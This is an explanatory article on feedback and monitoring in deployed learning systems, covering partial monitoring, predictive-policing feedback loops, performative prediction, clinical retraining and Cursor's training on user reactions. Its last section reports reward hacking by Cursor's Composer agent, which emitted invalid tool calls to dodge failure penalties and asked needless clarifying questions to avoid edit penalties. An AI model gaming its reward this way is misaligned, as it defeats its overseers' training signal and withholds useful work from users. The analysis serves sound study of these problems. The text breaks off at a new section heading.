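# Feedback and monitoring in deployed learning systems: what a system learns from its own effects, and how harms are detected

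## What feedback does a deployed learning system get from its own actions?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes partly from data rather than wholly from rules a programmer wrote. Video sites use such systems to pick the next clip, banks to decide on loans, and software companies to answer questions in plain language. Engineers first train the system by giving it examples or letting it try things, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until its output improves on some measure. Then they deploy it, putting it to work on real users and cases. Some of the effects of its actions come back as data, such as a click, a rating or a repaid loan. The people who run the system can use this data to improve it and to find out whether it does harm, but data that works well for improving the system may be nearly useless for detecting harm.

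A household thermostat reads the temperature in the hall and switches the furnace on when the reading falls below a set point, say 20°C. The rule that turns a reading into a switch position is the thermostat's policy. A heating engineer wrote this rule, and it stays the same for the life of the device.

A heating controller can learn when to start the furnace so that the house is warm at seven in the morning. Its designers specify a reward, a number that scores each morning, rather than a start time, and an algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes the total reward over time. This approach is called reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is minus the square of the gap between the hall temperature at seven and 20°C, minus one point for each unit of gas. Starting at 6:30 leaves the hall at 18°C and burns 2 units, so the morning scores −4 − 2 = −6. Starting at 6:00 reaches 20°C on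 4 units and scores −4. Starting at 5:30 also reaches 20°C but burns 5 units, for −5. After enough mornings of trial, the controller settles on 6:00. The reward is its training signal, the quantity that the algorithm adjusts the system to increase. Systems that only make predictions also have a training signal, usually the size of their errors, which the algorithm tries to reduce.

### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

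*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a thermostat to distinguish three ways that the effects of a system's actions feed back to it.

Control feedback determines a system's next action. For example, a furnace heats a hall until the temperature reading rises far enough, and then it stops. The heating adjusts to the weather, which can make the system look clever, but its rule stays fixed and it learns nothing. Cruise control in a car works the same way.

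Behavioural feedback changes the policy. For example, the record of past mornings changed the controller's rule for picking the start time, so the start moved from 6:30 to 6:00.

Exogenous feedback is change in the surrounding world that the system helped to cause. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that if many homes install finer control, residents may come to expect a different level of comfort, and the electrical load of whole towns may shift. The controller in any one home cannot measure either change, though both may eventually alter the conditions in which it works.

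The same division fits a content recommender, a system that picks what to show each user. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a video app that plays a clip immediately and lets the viewer swipe to skip it. When a viewer skips two cooking clips and the app's current rule shows football instead, that is control feedback. Behavioural feedback occurs overnight, when an algorithm compares how long people watched after different choices and revises the rule. Exogenous feedback occurs when the people who make videos notice what the app promotes and film more of it, perhaps turning to outrage and conspiracy. The white paper presents this last step as a possibility, not a measured effect.

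A designer could try to make the system account for such shifts by having it record more of the world and plan further ahead. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this is possible in practice, because the system would need observations rich enough and a planning horizon long enough to predict how a whole domain reacts.

### Four ways in which a deployed system may change

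Some deployed learning systems keep learning after release, and the cycle can be short. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that learns continuously. After the app displays an item, the system waits a while for the viewer's reaction, then sends the log straight to training. It periodically copies the new parameters to the servers that answer live requests. The whole cycle often takes about 30 minutes. *Monolith* (2022) describes a recommender that transfers parameters every few minutes and keeps each transfer small by sending only the entries that training has updated since the last one. People built the pipelines in both systems, but software runs the routine updates without them.

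When a system is retrained periodically, engineers close the feedback loop by collecting logs, then training, testing and releasing a new version. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL" because people do by hand roughly what a reinforcement-learning algorithm does automatically. The group observed in 2022 that many applications combined occasionally updated prediction models with hand-written rules for acting on the predictions.

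Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems from control theory. In a closed loop, the system's output feeds back into its input. Retraining alone does not create such a loop. A weather model that trains each night on the day's weather is open-loop because its forecasts do not change the weather. A lending model is closed-loop if its new data come only from people who got loans, because its own decisions then select what it learns from.

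A third way a deployed system can change is through its memory, which leaves its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training sets) unchanged. Memory matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. The agents in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) keep their weights frozen and store what they have learned in the software around the model. An agent's memory does not necessarily change after release. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes an agent named ExpeL, which gathers experience and extracts lessons from it before deployment, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, whose memory keeps changing during use. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) does not count storing a record as learning unless the agent reuses it.

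Memory can resemble two of the three kinds of feedback. Earlier messages in a single conversation look like control feedback, because a fixed rule uses them to produce the next reply. Notes that an agent writes after a failure and consults on the next task are closer to behavioural feedback. Gilbert and colleagues support this reading by counting better prompting of a chatbot, along with retraining, as behavioural feedback. In this case, either the agent's surrounding software or a user who edits the notes closes the loop.

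Finally, a system may not change at all, like a plain thermostat or a language model that its developer has released and left alone. Control feedback still operates in such a system. Exogenous change also still occurs, since students write differently once a chatbot exists, even if no one ever updates it. But these effects don't change the policy unless people build a route back to it.

### Partial, delayed and implicit feedback

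Suppose the route exists. What comes back along it is thinner than one might expect.

A heating controller starts the furnace once each morning. If it starts at six, the log records the result, but not what would have happened if it had started at half past five that day. This feedback is partial because it covers only the action the system took. Sometimes the system gets no feedback even on that action. Pagan and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms learn only about the skills of candidates who got the job, and that predictive policing registers crime only in neighbourhoods where police patrol. Rejecting a candidate produces no evidence of how well that person would have done the job.

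The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse to see its result. When the heating controller explores, the hall is occasionally cold. But a bank would have to lend money to people it expects to default, and it probably won't want to do much of that.

Feedback also arrives late. *WeiPS* (2020), which describes a framework for large-scale online learning, notes a delay between a user seeing an item and reacting to it, so training has to wait. If the wait is too short, a purchase made the next day is logged as no purchase, but a longer wait means the system trains on older behaviour. An effect that builds up over a year, such as a debt or a habit, develops too slowly for any window an advertising system could use. Delay also makes it harder to assign credit to particular actions. Gilbert and colleagues compare a driving system that gets its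 only reward at the end of a trip to a student graded only on a final exam, who can't tell much from the mark about which week went wrong.

The third weakness is that most signals are implicit. The app records that a viewer reached the end of a clip, but not whether the clip was worth the viewer's time, so watch time becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. In the app that Gilbert and colleagues imagine, the next video starts automatically when the last one finishes, so watch time would keep accumulating after a viewer fell asleep. Explicit ratings measure viewers' opinions more directly, but they come only from the people who choose to give them.

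### Harm that leaves no record

After a deployed system takes an action *a*, it records an observation *o*, and the algorithm computes a reward *R*(*o*) from that record. The action may also do some harm *h*, to the user or to anyone else. The algorithm searches for a policy that makes the sum of *R*(*o*) large. Because *h* does not appear in that sum, it can influence the policy only through *o*.

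Two hypothetical houses have identical halls, furnaces and gas meters. The back bedroom is comfortable in one, but in the other its radiator barely works, mould spreads behind the wardrobe, and the lodger who sleeps there falls ill. For every start time, the hall sensor and gas meter give the same readings in both houses. On the first morning the controller has no data, so it acts the same way in both. That action gives the same *o*, so the controller has the same history on the second morning and again acts the same way, and so on each morning. (If the readings are random, the argument holds with "the same probabilities" in place of "the same".) So *h* has no influence on how the policy changes, whatever the algorithm or amount of data. The harm need not get worse, since a change of start time might happen to warm the back bedroom.

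Mathematicians have studied this situation under the name partial monitoring, where "monitoring" means what the learner itself observes. In the version analysed in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018), each action has a loss that depends on a hidden outcome, and the learner receives only a feedback symbol, never the loss. The paper measures performance by regret, which is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. One of its examples has two actions, two outcomes, a loss of 1 for each mismatch, and the same symbol whatever happens. A spam filter that files every message and gets no feedback on whether it was right fits this example. Let *p* be its probability of filing a given message as spam. Its expected loss on that message is 1 − *p* if every message is spam and *p* if none is. The filter receives the same symbols in both worlds,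 so *p* is the same in both and the two losses add up to 1. Over *n* messages they add up to *n*, so in at least one world the filter's expected loss is *n*/2 or more, while the right fixed action would have lost nothing. Lattimore and Szepesvári class such games as "hopeless".

The game is no longer hopeless if the system has a third action, "don't know", which incurs a fixed loss and reveals the true label, because the system needs the true label only occasionally. Regret then grows as the square root of *n* if that loss is positive but no more than half the loss from a mistake, and as *n* to the power 2/3 if it is higher. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million messages is about 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, compared with at least 500,000 in the hopeless game.

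*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question-answering service in which a router selects whether the user gets an answer from a weak, cheap language model or a strong, expensive one.

| Action | Cost if the weak answer is right | Cost if the weak answer is wrong | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the weak model's answer | 0 | more than 1 | none |
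| Query the strong model and serve its answer | 1 | 1 | whether the weak answer was right |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is five times the penalty for calling the strong model, the router should use the weak model whenever that model's chance of error is below one in five. But the router can estimate that chance only from cases where it called the strong model, so a router that always used the weak model would accumulate wrong answers without recording any errors.

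Even this is an easy version of the problem. Balagopalan and colleagues assume that the strong model is always correct, and in the theory the learner has the complete table of losses before the first round. A company that deploys a product seldom has such a table, because someone must think of a harm, such as mould, before anyone can assign it a loss.

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. The standard assumption is that an agent always observes its reward, but *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers agents that observe it only under certain conditions, such as in places that have instruments. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also uses the word "hopeless" for the case where rewards are never observable.

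A trace in *o* is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the owner puts a humidity sensor in the back bedroom, and its readings go into the log. If *R* still counts only the hall temperature and the gas, the algorithm receives the humidity readings but gives them no weight. Someone must also change the reward or act on the readings directly.

### Training signal and monitoring

Monitoring makes it possible to act on the reading directly. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, and "post-deployment" as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation. They want monitoring to confirm that the system works as expected in real conditions, catch unforeseen outputs, and identify unexpected consequences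 of using the system in a new setting. To keep the subject manageable, they limit the report to the system and the components it immediately interacts with, which would probably exclude the lodger's health. To include it, monitoring has to mean observing a live system and its effects to find faults or harms, whether or not anyone uses the result for training.

A training signal is used to change a system's policy, so it must be a number, and it must be frequent enough and easy enough to collect for an algorithm to use. Monitoring is used to find out what is happening, and a single letter of complaint or a photograph can be enough for that.

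Training feedback and monitoring also differ in who or what receives the information. An algorithm processes the training signal, using quantities its designers chose in advance. Monitoring information goes to a person or an organisation, sometimes through automatic alarms, and they can notice something odd and ask a question nobody had planned to ask.

A training signal also changes the system's parameters automatically, whereas monitoring leaves the operator to decide what to do. The operator may repair the radiator, rewrite the reward, withdraw the product, compensate the lodger, or file the report and do nothing. That last possibility is a weakness of monitoring, since a warning has no effect until somebody acts on it.

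Whether a measurement is feedback or monitoring depends on how it is used, so the same quantity can serve as either. Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, a form of documentation for systems that change after release. In these reports, designers must list "oversight metrics", which they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why they left each one out. Differences in performance between demographic groups are one example. A count of complaints could begin as an oversight metric and later enter the reward. The algorithm would then try to reduce the count, which may fall because the system has fewer faults or only because the complaint button has become harder to find.

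Monitoring does not automatically detect more than the learner does. The controller treats the two houses alike because it relies on hall temperatures and gas bills, and a dashboard built from the same data would show both houses as healthy. Somebody has to inspect the back bedroom to find the mould, or the lodger has to know where to report it.

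## What happens when a system changes the data it later learns from?

The heating controller missed the mould because nothing recorded it. Recorded data can also mislead a system if its own decisions help determine what gets recorded.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Officers then record crimes in the places they visit, and those records feed the next round of suggestions. PredPol, a product that the Los Angeles police used, treated crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raised the forecast for its area. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this cycle over time and distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents phone in. Only discovered incidents depend directly on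 where the software sent the officers.

### An urn model of predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues simplify the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A, and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer spends the day in the area it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes, in the software's favour, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

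Suppose that a visit to either area has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, but past patrols have left 70 red balls and 30 black ones. Over the next 100 days the officer spends about 70 days in A and finds 7 crimes, and spends about 30 days in B and finds 3. The new balls have the same seven-to-three ratio as the old ones, so no one could tell from the urn that the two areas have the same crime rate. Chance still shifts the share of red balls a little, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and the share eventually settles. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. With 70 red and 30 black balls at the start, the share usually ends within ten points of 70%, whereas every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If a fair coin picked the area each day, the records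 would converge on equal crime rates.

Suppose the rate in B rises to 11% while the rate in A stays at 10%. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them. But if B holds 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the visits, and each visit is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, so B supplies 54.8% of the new balls. The same happens at any split between the two areas: B's share of the new balls is larger than the share it already holds. With probability 1, the fraction of visits that go to B approaches 100%.

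The urn can take a very long time to approach that limit. At average growth rates, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would need nearly 800 years of daily patrols before B had twice as many balls as A. So the 10% and 11% example shows a long-run mathematical result that no police force would operate long enough to observe.

The group's simulation of Oakland, California, moves much faster. It uses data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac assembled for an earlier simulation of PredPol there. The two areas with the most recorded incidents start with 609 and 379 balls. Their true rates, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, come from estimates of drug use. Each ball also has a 1% chance of vanishing each day, which imitates software that trains only on recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converges on sending the whole force to the first area, although the right share would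 be 56.7%.

Residents' calls weaken the effect because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is still wrong but much less so than 100%. The danger therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims usually report burglaries, but a drug sale usually enters the record only if an officer sees it.

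### Correcting for where the officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If the software sends the officer to A on 90% of days and to B on the other 10%, the force discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose again that both areas have a 10% rate. In 100 days, the officer finds about 9 crimes in 90 visits to A and about 1 in 10 visits to B. An average of 0.9 remain from each area after the discarding, so the recorded rates are equal.

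Instead of discarding records, a police force can keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol in its location. Survey statisticians have used this kind of estimator since 1952 for samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others. Either way, the force changes only the data that go into the software, so it doesn't need access to the vendor's code.

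The group also tried the correction on PredPol's own algorithm, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The correction kept the share of patrols around the right value, though with a good deal of noise, whereas the share fluctuated wildly from run to run without it.

The correction fixes only the imbalance in visits. If officers stopped and searched people more readily in A than in B, they would discover more crime per visit in A even if the true rates were equal, and the corrected records would preserve that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their remedy may fail when discovered and reported crimes no longer reflect true crime.

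All these results come from mathematics and simulation, although later writing sometimes makes this unclear. For instance, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, credit Ensign and colleagues with having "documented" the effect in a predictive policing system. There is some field evidence about PredPol's predictions. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation which found that the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A runaway loop would produce that pattern, but so would a single round of training on skewed arrest records. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to follow the predictions over time and see whether the skew grew.

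### When the prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, crime stays the same and only the records change. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and sets out a theory of what happens when an organisation keeps retraining its model on the results.

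Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Standard theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on the model with parameters θ. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

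PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case and its outcome, and ℓ is a loss such as squared error. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, because it determines the predictions and also affects the data used to evaluate them.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

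Suppose a lender forecasts θ defaults for every hundred loans in a district and sets its interest rate accordingly. Higher rates push more borrowers into default, so the average number of defaults per hundred loans is 10 + 0.5θ. Each year the lender refits θ to the latest results by minimizing squared error, which makes the new θ equal to last year's average.

| Year | Forecast in use (θ) | Average defaults | Gap |
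|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The gap halves every year, and the forecast approaches the stable point, where θ = 10 + 0.5θ, so θ = 20. If the random scatter around the average stays the same throughout, prediction error is lowest at the stable point, which is therefore also the performative optimum. Over four years, defaults have risen from 10 to 18.75 per hundred, and they are approaching 20, twice the level in the first year. To the lender's analysts, these years look like steady improvement, because squared error depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, not on the number of defaults.

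*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) addresses this problem in general terms. It describes how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no feasible test could tell them apart. The paper also discusses whether such predictors are worth having. They probably would not be for the borrowers in the district.

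If the district reacts more strongly, with average defaults of 10 + 1.5θ, the successive fits are 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25. The next would be about 132 defaults per hundred loans, which is impossible, so the pattern must break before then, perhaps because the lender leaves the district. This loop does more damage than the one that settled down, but it is easier to notice because the gap between forecast and outcome grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5 to 33.75. An analyst who watched only prediction error would miss the loop that settled down.

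Veprikov and colleagues find a similar division in a more general model of repeated learning, which they tested on synthetic data. Depending on the conditions, the distribution of a model's errors either shrinks to a spike at zero or spreads out without limit. The errors can shrink when people follow predictions closely and the results go back into training. For example, if a house-price model is trained on sales at prices it recommended, its errors get smaller partly because the market has moved towards its estimates.

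### When retraining settles down

In the lending example, retraining converges if the slope is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence, ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two quantities describe the loss. A large γ means that the loss curves upward steeply around its minimum, so moving away from the best fit raises the loss quickly, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error in the example, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of the reaction's slope, so the general condition reduces to the one in the example.

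When the condition holds, each round of retraining cuts the distance to a unique stable point by at least a fixed proportion. If the condition fails, or if the loss lacks one of the required properties, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the reaction jumps suddenly. This could describe how drivers respond to a forecast that rates a road's traffic from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed), if they fill the road when the forecast is below one half and avoid it otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and the road is jammed whenever the forecast is 0.

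Even when retraining settles, it may not reach the optimum. In a simplified version of another example, a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, plus a fifth of the amount by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% makes the chance 75%, so it is stable, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance to only 76.7%. This forecast is too high, yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If the forecast is about a borrower instead, the forecaster gains by making the borrower more predictable, whether that means more likely to repay or more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the reaction to the forecast is weak and the loss is well behaved, but both are defined by prediction error, not the borrower's welfare.

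The theory also assumes that the data distribution depends only on the model currently deployed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. A few years of expensive loans could leave a district poorer even after rates came down, but D(θ) can't represent that lasting effect. The paper's experiment doesn't test the assumption, because it starts from real credit data but simulates how applicants alter their details in response to the lender's model.

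### A simulation of clinical retraining

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a loop of this kind with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients died, and the model predicted which ones would. The researchers assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the patient would receive palliative care instead of treatment and die as a result. They therefore changed that patient's recorded outcome from survival to death, then retrained the model on the altered records. They changed nothing when the model wrongly predicted survival, because they assumed these patients would receive treatment and die anyway.

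In the main experiment, the group trained a logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) on 10% of the records and used 70% to stand in for new patients arriving in batches. They kept the remaining 20% as a test set and never altered its outcomes. The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for one in five of the patients who survived. After each update, the program reset the alarm threshold to keep that rate at 20% on the combined training and update records.

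In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new patients, 100 will die whatever happens. At its starting false positive rate, the model wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. If doctors trust it completely, the records then show 280 deaths, including 180 patients who would have lived. The retrained model therefore predicts death more readily. The program also sets the threshold too low, because it uses only patients still recorded as survivors, and that group no longer includes the survivors who looked sickest. On the untouched test set, the false positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates.

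The usual summary measure, AUC, stayed nearly flat. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose the alarm sounds for scores above 0.5, a patient who dies has a score of 0.9, and three survivors have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives one false alarm. If retraining raises the scores to 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, there are two false alarms, but the ranking is the same and AUC is 1 both times. With random forests, another type of classifier, however, AUC fell so far that a model trained once on the earliest records did better than one that kept retraining under the loop.

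The false positive rate revealed the loop only because the simulation had a test set with true outcomes, which a hospital would not have. If clinicians trusted the model completely, every patient it wrongly flagged would die and be recorded as a correct prediction. Adam and colleagues suggest looking instead for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted. If the model had predicted 70 of the 100 unavoidable deaths in the example, that share would jump from 70% to 89%, and such a large improvement right after deployment should be a cause for concern.

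The choice of training data affected how fast the problem grew. One quick update on the latest batch alone was worst. Refitting on only the past year's data was also among the worst options, though earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended it for keeping up with change. Including the original training records helped, since no prediction had influenced them. The problem also grew more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. The best remedy tested was to discard every new patient for whom the model had predicted death. This resembles the policing correction, but the reason for it is different. The crime records were accurate but unbalanced, so reweighting could correct them. Reweighting could not correct these patients' records because the outcomes themselves were wrong.

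Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Real doctors would overrule some predictions, and some patients would survive palliative care. The study shows what retraining does once predictions have corrupted the records, but it doesn't measure how often doctors let that happen.

### People who learn from a biased system

People can also pick up a system's errors. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants in total, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

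In the first experiment, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each array was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. A new group of 50 people first did the task without the network and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then continued the task, seeing the network's answer to each array after giving their own. Their share of "more sad" answers averaged 56.3% during this stage and reached 61.4% by the last block of trials. These figures count the answers people gave before seeing the network's response to the same array, so the participants had learned a bias rather than copied an answer.

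The researchers repeated the chain with people in place of the network. The second group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first, and the third group showed no significant change from its baseline. The difference came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from its being labeled an AI. When participants saw other people's answers but believed an AI had produced them, the participants' bias grew from 49.0% to 54.6% over the experiment.

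The network exaggerated a three-point bias because the participants' answers it learned from were right only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct labels, with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. They then gave it random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help to predict the label, always choosing the more common label produces the fewest errors. The participants' answers fell between these two extremes.

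In a second task, 120 participants watched moving dots and estimated the percentage that moved to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by about 25 points. The biased algorithm shifted their own estimates by about 2 points from baseline, and by more in a follow-up in which 50 people worked only with it. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence of the two was equal.

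Another experiment, with 100 people, used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. Participants who saw samples of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

Unlike the policing and hospital studies, these experiments measured real changes in people. But nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the snowball effect that Glickman and Sharot describe is an extrapolation from one turn of the loop. The tasks were also short, and people judging a dozen faces in half a second are more open to suggestion than they would be in most decisions at work.

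### Loops that preserve or reduce bias

The same experiments also found a benefit. When people worked with the accurate dot-counting algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. A feedback loop can therefore pass on a system's accuracy as well as its errors.

Pagan and colleagues argue more broadly that feedback can leave bias unchanged or even remove it. They classify feedback loops by which part of the decision process a decision changes, and illustrate each type with a simulated platform that recommends one video to 1,000 users in two groups.

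| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands their accent | The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | The groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial bias against one group disappeared |
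| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people who got loans | Errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The policing urn is an ML model loop, because patrols determine which crimes enter the data. The lending example is an outcome loop, and the people who learned to see sadness went through an individual loop. A remedy for one type of loop may not work for another. For example, reweighting crime records can make up for missing visits, but it cannot undo a change in somebody's opinions.

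The feature loop gave the most encouraging result. The platform initially underestimated one group's interest in the video, but as it showed people the video and recorded whether they clicked, its estimates improved, and after 50,000 steps the bias was gone. The ML model loop also ended well, though slowly for one group, because the platform started with a useless model and could learn something even from lopsided data. Both results depend on the generous assumption that clicks reveal people's real interests. If one group clicked out of boredom, the platform would converge just as smoothly on the wrong estimate. The simulation shows that feedback can reduce bias, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

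Sometimes the people who deploy a system want it to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts self-fulfilling loops with self-negating ones, in which people act to prevent what the model predicts. For example, a hospital may use a model to find patients who are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, and offer them follow-up care. If the care works, the prediction turns out false, so a rise in prediction error may be a sign of success. But in the new records, the patients whom the care kept well look like patients who were never at risk. Unless the hospital also records who received the care, a model retrained on these records may stop recommending follow-up care for such patients.

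## What happens when a product is trained on its users' reactions?

A software product can log a user's reaction within seconds, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn a patient's outcome. The product can record whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested line of code, or whether someone chatting with an assistant taps a thumb or heart icon. Several companies now convert these reactions into rewards for training language models.

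### From keystrokes to rewards

Cursor's code editor includes a language model called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model should sometimes suggest nothing. According to Cursor, GitHub's rival product Copilot used a separate filter in 2022 to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient method, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely.

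Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and making no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion with probability *p* of acceptance then scores 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 on average, so it is worth making only if *p* is above 1/4. Cursor reports that the new Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly fewer interruptions.

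In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that starts when software in the editor records what users do after each response. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from conversations with the current version, and its data pipeline condenses them into rewards. The training program uses these rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor then runs regression tests, including its own benchmark, to check that the new version is not significantly worse at anything they cover. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and users' reactions to it feed the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users may meet several versions in a day.

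Training on users' reactions soon after collecting them helps keep the rewards relevant to the current model. Each reward reflects the behaviour of the version that earned it, so if the model has changed a lot since then, training may correct habits it no longer has. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data makes it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The company tested Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users. The company reported that edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, and doesn't make clear whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Those two measures also reflect users' reactions, so they can't show whether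 the code improved in ways users didn't notice.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, or obtaining a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In one, the problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to do things such as read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

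Ordinary training can explain this behavior without any cunning on the model's part, although the post describes it as something the model "figured out". Penalties made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely. Broken calls drew no penalty, and they gained some of the probability that honest attempts lost, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. The post doesn't explain how the team found the problem.

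In the second, subtler hack, Composer started asking clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could bring a penalty but a question could not. Some of the questions were welcome, since a good programmer also asks when a request is ambiguous. But there was no point at which the reward stopped favoring more questions, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

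### The case for training on live users

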